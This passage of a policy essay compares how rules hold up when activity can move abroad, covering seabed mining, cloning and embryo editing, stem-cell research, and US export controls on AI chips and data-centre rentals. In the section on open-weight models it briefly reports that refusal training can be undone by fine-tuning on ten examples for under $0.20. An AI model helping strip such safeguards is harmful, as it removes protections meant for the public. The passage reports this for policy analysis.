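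NOAA has never issued a permit for commercial mining. In May 2026 it certified one of The Metals Company's exploration applications, a step before a licence, and conservation groups sued in September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency withheld studies the public had a right to see. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on its combined application by mid-December. Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026) reports that the government also auctioned leases off American Samoa in November. Those leases are in American waters, where the Authority has no role.

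The legality of the American licences is disputed. The United States argues that a treaty does not bind a state that never joined it, and that mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. Its critics reply that almost every other state has accepted the common heritage rule for so long that it now binds everyone. No court is likely to settle this soon, since the United States has not accepted the authority of the tribunal in Hamburg.

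### What the other states have done

At the Authority's July 2026 meeting, France and Spain said that mining outside its control would be outside international law. China and Russia objected to the overlap with reserved areas. The American observer replied that NOAA had only announced receiving the applications, not approved them. In June, a Chinese state institute had declared that no country, member or not, should bypass the Authority, as Ruan (2026) reported for the China News Service. China also has commercial reasons to defend the system, because its companies and agencies hold more of the Authority's 31 exploration contracts than any other country's.

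By then 46 countries wanted a pause or moratorium on deep-sea mining anywhere, mostly because they feared damage to little-known ecosystems. Japan, though a member of the Authority, moved the other way in March 2026, when it signed a memorandum to share seabed research with the United States. The memorandum, published by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the US Department of Commerce (2026), calls the United States "the global leader" in developing these minerals commercially. Diplomats saw it as an extraordinary show of support, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan, U.S. agree to team up on seabed mining*. The memorandum does not commit Japan to recognise American mining licences.

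The Authority cannot punish the United States, but it has some power over The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga have contracts with the Authority for parts of the same seabed. In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The two subsidiaries sued it in June 2026, the first case of its kind before the Hamburg chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). They asked the judges to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the judges let it continue but unanimously ordered the Authority to explain its questions and give the companies reasonable time to answer, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026).

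Two days later the Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract for another five years. Many members said that this did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace called the extension a dangerous precedent, because the company could keep its place in the international system while it applied to the United States for the same ground. The inquiry had found nothing yet, and a court might have overturned a refusal. Cancelling the contract is the strongest penalty the Authority has, but the penalty is weaker if the company can get an American permit instead.

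The company would still need help from abroad. It plans to use a mining ship belonging to Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland, and Switzerland is a member of the Authority. Members have promised not to recognise claims to the international seabed made outside the convention, and NOAA conceded in 2017 that an American company's rights "are not secured internationally". A bank may hesitate to finance a mine if other countries do not recognise the owner's title to it.

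Members could raise these costs. *Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) proposes borrowing from the rules against illegal fishing, which close ports to suspect boats and markets to their catch. The plan resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban, but it would be harder to apply. Fish are still recognizable when they reach port, whereas metal from nodules could be refined in the United States and sold inside a battery. A similar problem defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs. Members would also have to turn away products from the world's largest economy. The United States can offer inducements too, because the 1980 law lets it designate countries with compatible rules as "reciprocating states", though members of the convention could hardly accept without breaking their own obligations.

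### Which conditions made the difference

| | CFCs | Deep-seabed minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Ready within a few years | Mines on land, but China dominates much of the refining |
| Producers | A few large chemical companies | No commercial mining yet |
| Effect of the rules on the United States | Benefits far above costs | Royalties to pay and less control over supply |
| Cost of staying outside | Loss of trade | Insecure title, but no trade ban |

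American interests probably mattered most. The United States had reason to cut CFCs whatever others did, partly because substitutes were cheap. Its gain from cheating in the earlier formula was therefore negative, and nobody had to deter it. The trade ban and the fund were needed to bring in countries with less to gain. A trade ban might discourage a small country from issuing its own seabed licences, but it would be much less likely to stop the United States while American leaders think they need the metals.

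A general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI, which is used across most of the economy, lacks several of these conditions. It has thousands of uses and no obvious substitute, whereas a refrigerator maker can replace one gas with another. The leading states expect large gains from developing it further. A trade ban on products made with it would cover much of world commerce, and inspectors could seldom tell from a product how it was made. Frontier AI does have few producers, which would make licensing easier to administer, but their governments would be no more willing to accept it.

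The ozone negotiators regulated a short list of substances rather than the whole chemical industry. Each substance had a limited set of uses for which engineers could find alternatives, and the negotiators added to the list as substitutes appeared. Barrett takes the same approach when he advises splitting climate policy by gas. For a general-purpose technology, this would mean choosing a particular dangerous use or ingredient that the strongest states could give up with little loss.

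## Human embryo editing and cloning: research that moves to permissive countries

Opponents of national limits on research often argue that a rule that doesn't apply worldwide only moves the work elsewhere. The ozone treaty dealt with that risk through its trade ban, but reproductive medicine has no equivalent. The main treaty in the field, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, prohibits genetic changes that children would inherit, but it binds only about 30 European countries. Britain, China, Russia and the United States have not joined it.

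### The cloning treaty that became a declaration

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN to draft a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. Almost every government opposed this kind of cloning. But researchers can also clone an embryo and take stem cells from it after a few days, without implanting it. They called this therapeutic cloning because they hoped to turn the cells into replacement tissue for patients. The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries wanted to ban this too, because it destroys the embryo.

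By 2003 there were two rival drafts of a convention on cloning, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. One, a total ban, had 45 sponsors, including the United States, and the other, a narrower ban, had 14, including China, Britain and Japan. On 6 November, Iran, speaking for the Islamic countries, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. China, France, Russia and Britain voted for it, and the United States voted against.

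Governments gave up on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration, which the General Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning that is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", wording that South Africa's delegate called deliberately ambiguous. The United States voted in favour, while China, France and Britain voted against. Russia missed the vote but later said it had meant to vote in favour. Britain's delegate blamed the "intransigence" of states that would not let others decide for themselves about therapeutic cloning (United Nations, 2005).

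Supporters of the total ban argued on practical grounds that once laboratories routinely made cloned embryos, a clinic would only have to implant one, and an inspector would struggle to prevent that. But by insisting on the wider ban, they lost a treaty against reproductive cloning, which nearly everybody wanted to stop.

Cloned babies did not follow. A company called Clonaid claimed to have produced one in December 2002 but never offered proof, and there has been no credible report since. A gap in the law attracts researchers only if it allows work worth doing, and there is little reason to clone a baby. Cloning animals often fails or produces sick offspring, and few people have a medical reason to want a cloned child.

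### An embryo sent to Mexico

Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, have a little DNA of their own, and children inherit it from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal diseases. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors remove the chromosomes from a donor egg with healthy mitochondria and replace them with the mother's. A daughter born this way could pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

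John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to such a disease. Only one of five eggs became an embryo with normal chromosomes. According to the team's later account, quoted in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017), the doctors worked on the eggs in New York, froze the embryo and shipped it to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara, Mexico, which transferred it to the mother. She returned to New York to give birth, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*. The clinic's ethics board in Mexico had approved the procedure, but no American board had. The boy was born in April 2016, and the news came out that September.

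An American budget law led to the detour. Since December 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, to spend money on accepting applications for trials that involve inheritable changes to embryos. Such trials are illegal without the agency's acceptance, so the law effectively bans them. In August 2017 the FDA (2017) told Zhang in a letter that the modified embryo counted as an unlicensed drug and that he had exported it unlawfully. He had promised in April 2016 not to use the technique again in the United States for procedures abroad without authorisation, but he was still advertising the technique. The FDA demanded a written reply but imposed no penalty in the letter.

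The FDA could object because so much of the work had happened in New York. If Zhang had moved the whole procedure to Guadalajara, the agency would have had little basis for objecting.

Zhang said that in Mexico "there are no rules". Chan, Palacios‐González and Medina Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science*, reply that Mexico regulated both medical research and assisted reproduction, and that his team may have broken federal rules. They worry more about how such visits affect the host country. Conservative groups in Mexico already wanted to restrict embryo research, and the bad publicity helped them. If Mexico tightens its law, a rich foreign clinic can go elsewhere, but most Mexican scientists cannot.

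Something similar had already happened in China. After the FDA began to require permission for a related technique in 2001, Zhang worked on it with doctors in Guangzhou. In 2003 they reported a pregnancy in which no baby survived, and China banned the technique the same year. A country may be permissive only because it has not yet had a reason to write a rule, and the arrival of the first foreign team can prompt it to write one.

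Britain's Parliament legalised mitochondrial replacement under licence in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle published results for their first eight babies in July 2025. Zhang gained a lead of several years by going to Mexico, but one birth provided far less evidence about safety.

### He Jiankui and the missing penalty

In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. His team had altered a gene in the embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), the team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two of the women became pregnant and had three babies between them. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. *Making sense of it all* recounts that Chinese investigators found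 the team had other people take the men's blood tests to get around this.

*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) points out that a 2003 guideline already forbade what He Jiankui did, though many commentators blamed unclear Chinese rules. The guideline had no penalty attached, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine without a licence. He was sentenced to three years in prison and fined 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. The maximum prison term for similar conduct is 10 years in Britain and 20 in France, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*.

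The case is only partly an example of relocation, because the experiment's leader was a Chinese scientist working in China. Some foreigners did work on the secret team, and critics called the experiment "ethical dumping", the practice of moving unethical research to a country with weaker controls. The leader was also easy to catch, because the court found that he and his colleagues had acted for "personal fame and gain", and he could not become famous without disclosing the experiment. A private clinic with discreet customers would have much less reason to disclose its work.

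China then added the missing penalty by amending its criminal law, effective 1 March 2021, as *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* reports. The amendment makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. National guidelines issued in July 2024 rule out any clinical research on heritable editing for now. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) adds general rules, effective May 2026, for testing new biomedical technologies on patients.

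### The companies that may go abroad

Several American companies took up embryo editing in 2025. In June, Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio, in California, was raising money to develop the technology. The company's aims included enhancing desirable traits as well as eliminating inherited diseases. In November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that another company, Preventive, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive had raised about $30 million. Its chief executive, Lucas Harrington, said the company would not try to create a baby unless research first showed that editing was safe.

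Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, was the first to announce such plans publicly. She told NPR (2025) that her company, then called Manhattan Project, wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency". The company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. Tie attributed the closure to "co-founder conflict", according to Undark (2026), though the press release for her next company described it as a "constructive conclusion".

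That next company, Origin Genomics, promises to operate only in the United States and says it focuses only on research. It also intends to offer mitochondrial replacement if American law changes to allow it. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal restrictions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The Center campaigns against inheritable editing. In September 2026 the company was testing its methods on cells in New York, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

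None of these companies has announced a pregnancy in any country. Tie plans to change or get around the law at home, which would give her access to American patients and investors without having to move. For a company like hers, the possibility of going abroad may be most useful as an argument for looser rules at home.

It is also not obvious where companies would go. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, cited by Zou and colleagues, found that 70 had clear policies against inheritable editing and none allowed it. South Africa's May 2024 research guidelines have a more encouraging tone than other countries', but elsewhere a company would mostly be relying on the lack of a clear rule. That may not reassure investors much after what happened in Mexico and China.

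### What happened to American stem-cell research after 2001

The best measurements come from a milder restriction. Scientists in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

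Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They separately counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells each year. Because science was spreading to other countries anyway, they compared these papers with 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also began growing rapidly in 1998 with American work, but the president's policy did not apply to it.

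To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose both fields start with 100 American papers for every 100 foreign ones. A few years later, there are 90 American papers per 100 foreign ones in RNA interference and 54 per 100 in stem cells. The general spread of science explains the fall to 90. The stem-cell figure is 54 ÷ 90, or 60 per cent, of the expected level, so the shortfall is 40 per cent.

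The real shortfall was 35 to 40 per cent overall, falling from about 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 to about 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. Among American institutions, only the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but was unaffected after that, whereas the number of purely American papers fell much further.

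Furman and colleagues admit that uncertainty about the policy, which began with the 2000 election, may have caused some of the shortfall. It is also hard to tell whether research moved, because the study compares American output with foreign output. A 40 per cent shortfall could mean that Americans wrote 40 per cent fewer papers, which would be lost or delayed research, or that foreigners wrote two-thirds more, which would look more like research growing elsewhere.

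By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found no significant overall effect on the United States after an early lag. Their study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, covered 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. The table gives its figures for shares of world publications.

| Countries | Human embryonic stem cells | RNA interference |
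|---|---|---|
| United States (limits on federal money) | 34% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 25% |

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Both found that American research lagged at first and then recovered, but Vakili and colleagues followed the field for three more years, when many more papers were published. They also credited each paper to every country with an author on it, so work done mostly in Israel with one American colleague counted as American too.

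Scientists seem to have adjusted mostly through new funding and new co-authors, though some emigrated, such as Roger Pedersen, who left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001. Americans used their existing connections, working with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. State funding also drew the research to a few places, with California alone accounting for 30 per cent of American publications.

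So the American limits mainly delayed research by several years and shifted it towards rich universities, a few states and foreign partners. But they restricted only one source of money, and a ban would presumably have done more. The restrictive countries in the table, such as Germany and Italy, had a share of stem-cell research less than half their share of RNA interference research. Their laws reduced the research at home but did not stop it worldwide.

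### When scientists held back

The strongest counterexample is from the 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments because they might create dangerous bacteria. No government had ordered this, and scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. The United States issued guidelines in 1976, and other countries adopted similar ones.

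Conditions favoured the pause. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The pause was also short, so nobody gave up much by waiting. It did not restrain the Soviet government, which was then expanding its secret biological weapons programme and later used the new methods in it.

Even the guidelines sent some research abroad. They required a high-security laboratory for work with the human insulin gene. A Harvard team under Walter Gilbert could not get one at home, so in 1978 it flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to comply. Contamination ruined the experiment, and a rival team working with the new company Genentech succeeded first by building the gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted less.

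Professional pressure has had mixed results in limiting embryo editing. *Nature* and *Science* rejected a 2015 Chinese paper on editing embryos that could not have developed into babies, but *Protein & Cell* published it. He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019, and no major journal has published his account of the births. Public funders in China and the United States will not pay for inheritable editing. These sanctions deter people who want university careers but have less effect on companies with private investors and paying customers.

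National approval still matters. In 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not go ahead because the Russian authorities had not approved it, according to Zou and colleagues. China, Russia and the United States have therefore all held back inheritable editing at home without a treaty requiring it. They lose little by this, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can already have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one. This restraint would be much less secure if editing could reliably make children more intelligent, because a government might then worry about what its rivals were doing.

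### How much has to move

Zhang moved one frozen embryo, and patients can travel too. A team that wanted to edit embryos would need a few skilled people, a good microscope and one of the world's thousands of fertility clinics. The team could be working before the host government noticed, and there is no international inspectorate for biology to look for it.

Moving a uranium enrichment plant would take years. The builders would need halls full of centrifuges, a large power supply and specialised parts, often from abroad. They could hardly do this without the host government's help, and that gives other states somebody to threaten or bargain with. (AI falls between the two, since a large data centre is hard to hide but a finished model is easy to copy.)

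The harm done when research moves abroad to avoid a rule matters as much as how easily it can move. If a rule stops nine out of ten clinics from editing embryos and the tenth moves abroad, the rule has still protected most of the children who would have been at risk. With an engineered pathogen, as in Bostrom's example, a single laboratory that moved could endanger everybody.

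## AI chips and data centres: control by one country's export rules

Training a frontier AI model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running for months in buildings that can use as much electricity as a small city. A company trying to escape a rule could not move all this abroad as easily as a clinic moved one embryo to Mexico. It would also need chips in the new country, and the United States requires a licence to send most of the best ones to China and many other countries, even when a foreign company makes them. No international body controls these licences, which are national law, but they are the nearest thing to worldwide control over who can develop AI.

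### Why compute can be controlled

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute (the computing power used to train and run models). Data and algorithms are easy to copy. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to control: large training runs need buildings and power supplies that outsiders can detect, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular customer, and regulators can measure compute by counting arithmetic operations.

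Refusing to sell is effective because few companies can supply the chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, at American urging. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.

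The finished chips are concentrated too. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. These are estimates, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide their computing power. A 2024 survey cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries.

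### Why a Taiwanese factory needs an American licence

An ordinary export control applies to goods leaving the country that imposes it. The United States' foreign direct product rule also covers some goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so TSMC needs an American licence to send a powerful AI chip from Taiwan to China, even though the chip never enters the United States.

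The rule works without a treaty with Taiwan because a foreign company that ignores it risks losing the American machines, software and spare parts it needs to keep operating. When the United States extended the rule in May 2020 to chips for the Chinese company Huawei, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei almost at once. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei that American officials said had broken the same rule.

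The United States began restricting AI chips for China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly slower versions that fell outside the limits, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover those too. Since November 2023 the controls have also covered chips bought by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to another country.

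American policy has changed direction. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the government made it possible for companies to sell China some powerful chips below the top rank, such as Nvidia's H200. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the American government's official gazette, shipments of each product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

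### Renting the chips that China could not buy

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a company in Beijing, whose engineers would send their data and instructions over the internet. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, reports that Chinese companies dominated this rental market in South-East Asia. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

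The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, restricts these rentals under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, describes how the rule works.

1. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world.
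2. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Data centres that are networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work among them.
3. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese ones above the limit.
4. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may lose access to American chips in future.

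Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this control has no such exemption. The Bureau will decide licence applications case by case. The control does not cover the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt in those countries if the exporters file reports. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

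Twelve million units is a low limit. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Garcia Herrero says the limit covers almost any AI data centre. The largest have hundreds of thousands of chips, but 758 chips draw only about one megawatt, little enough for an ordinary industrial building. Satellites can find the largest data centres by their size and heat, but finding one this small would depend mostly on sales records and honest operators. Ansari points out that power use doesn't show what a data centre is being used for, because a climate simulation can look much like AI training.

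The government now suggests that some of the older rentals already needed a licence, but Morrison Foerster calls its claims on this point "contestable". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Bureau normally writes its own. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

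### The first effects

Chinese AI developers expect to release models more slowly. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, usually makes a major release every six months. People familiar with its plans told The Business Times that this interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its computing power abroad. Its rival Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but may now delay it until 2027. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China could lag by up to nine months.

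These are forecasts, and the sources for the two companies' plans are unnamed. Z.AI's model was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The chip rule could add to that delay. On 23 November, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said it performed as well as models three or four times its size. If that is right, the company has already made up for some of the missing compute.

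The effect on data centres in Asia is easier to see. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) quotes the head of a company that tracks these prices, who said Asian operators were "trying to broker it into the US". The fall is modest, but most of the affected contracts would not need a licence for almost three more months.

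Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit, roughly $30 billion, in data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Its government has helped the United States despite having a great deal to lose. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the government advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist.

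Malaysia resembles the weak state in the deterrence formula, p × S > g. Its data centres could lose their supply of American chips, so the penalty, S, is large, and the Malaysian government cannot veto it. As with the nuclear sanctions that Miller studied, the threat works because the target depends on the United States. China depends less on American goodwill and has already lost legal access to the best chips, so the United States has less left to threaten it with.

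China can also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures the day after the United States released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China had already used its leverage in October 2025, when it announced new controls on exporting rare earths. It dominates the refining of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. The United States then suspended for one year a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes this as an exchange in which China also suspended its new controls.

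### A fixed limit loosens as algorithms improve

Some AI rules depend on how much compute a developer used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and the proxy becomes less accurate as engineers find ways to get the same ability from less compute.

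If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* every year, then after *t* years the ability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

If the compute needed to match the older model falls threefold each year, after three years it is 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer could then match that model with less than 4 per cent of the compute that would trigger the rule.

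A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance is close to the measured rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The last column of the table shows how long the training would take on 758 H100 chips if they ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 16-bit numbers. That is the most H100s that a data centre could rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

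| Compute needed for a given ability | Needed after three years | Training time on 758 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Does not fall | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10.6 years |
| Halves every 14 months | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 21 months |
| Halves every 8 months | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.6 months |
| Falls threefold a year | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.7 months |
| Halves every 5 months | 6.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 26 days |

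On the central estimate, a training run that would take more than ten years today would take less than six months. The rate may have changed since 2023, and the table leaves out distillation, which can shorten the work further. The Bureau could lower its limit every year to keep up, but it would then have to license more and more ordinary customers, such as universities and hospitals.

The leading developers also benefit from better algorithms, and they keep adding compute. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in three years, so a developer limited to a few hundred chips would reach today's abilities long after the leaders had moved on. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind while they remain effective. They are much less useful against a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability,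 such as a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, because they only delay the time when many people can train one.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without having to train it. Export officials can stop chips at a port, but no government can recall every copy of weights that are already online. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, says open-weight models are also "more competitive than ever".

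Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this training cheaply. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers did so with ten examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI had kept the model's weights private but let customers adjust it, so models with unpublished weights can also have this weakness. A company can, however, cut off a customer who misuses its service, but it cannot control a copy on someone else's computer.

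The United States briefly planned to control exports of model weights as well as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the worldwide system that the Trump administration abandoned, would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models, but only if the weights were unpublished. The November 2026 rule formally removed this control.

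Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives users to places where nobody can watch them. One of his examples is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and that American prosecutors had broken up by December 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, enough for a serious research laboratory but a small fraction of a frontier data centre. Other smugglers have presumably escaped detection. Even so, the case shows only that some demand moved out of sight, and the controls may still have reduced the total.

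His argument about poorer countries is stronger. Most of them cannot train a large model, so adapting a published one is their best chance of having AI that does not depend on a foreign company's servers. A ban on publishing weights would remove that chance, while countries with the chips could keep training their own models.

Models with published weights still depend on chips, because each new one has to be trained and serving millions of users takes many more. Moonshot and Z.AI have both published the weights of major models. If the November rule slows these companies down, it will also slow the supply of new models that anyone can download, but it will not affect models already in circulation.

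### Can China make its own chips?

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which designs AI chips that the Chinese company SMIC manufactures. Without ASML's most advanced machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and ruins more chips. China is also short of fast memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but it had not yet produced a working chip.

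In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. It had trained the underlying model on a version of Nvidia's chips made for the Chinese market, which was legal to sell until the rules changed in 2023. DeepSeek's success is often cited as proof that chip controls failed. It shows how much good engineers can do with limited hardware, but gives little indication of how they would manage with only Chinese chips, which is closer to the position that the November rule would put them in.

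American controls have probably sped up a drive for self-sufficiency in chips that China would have pursued anyway. The Chinese government set that goal in its 2015 industrial plan, well before 2022, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. Critics say the controls give China a reason to build its own supply, and they do help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. But they also make self-sufficiency more expensive, because Chinese factories cannot buy the best machines.

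### Could an international regime grow out of this?

Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who sees the American restrictions of 2022 and 2023 as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The countries that make AI chips and chipmaking machines could form their own version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and sell only to customers who accept inspection. They already have customer checks and export records, which would help an inspectorate locate the chips.

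The United States has three-quarters of the largest machines' computing power, and its present controls decide who else may have more. They do not limit what American companies may build or the size of the models they may train. The non-proliferation treaty is also unequal, but it at least promised other countries something in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as protecting American national security, and also says the United States wants the world to adopt its technology. Neither aim gives China a reason to accept the system.

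Other governments cannot rely on US export rules. In less than two years the United States published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, dropped it, allowed some sales to China and then restricted rentals. Congress may add more controls through the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). Malaysia had no vote on these changes and has no court in which to challenge them.

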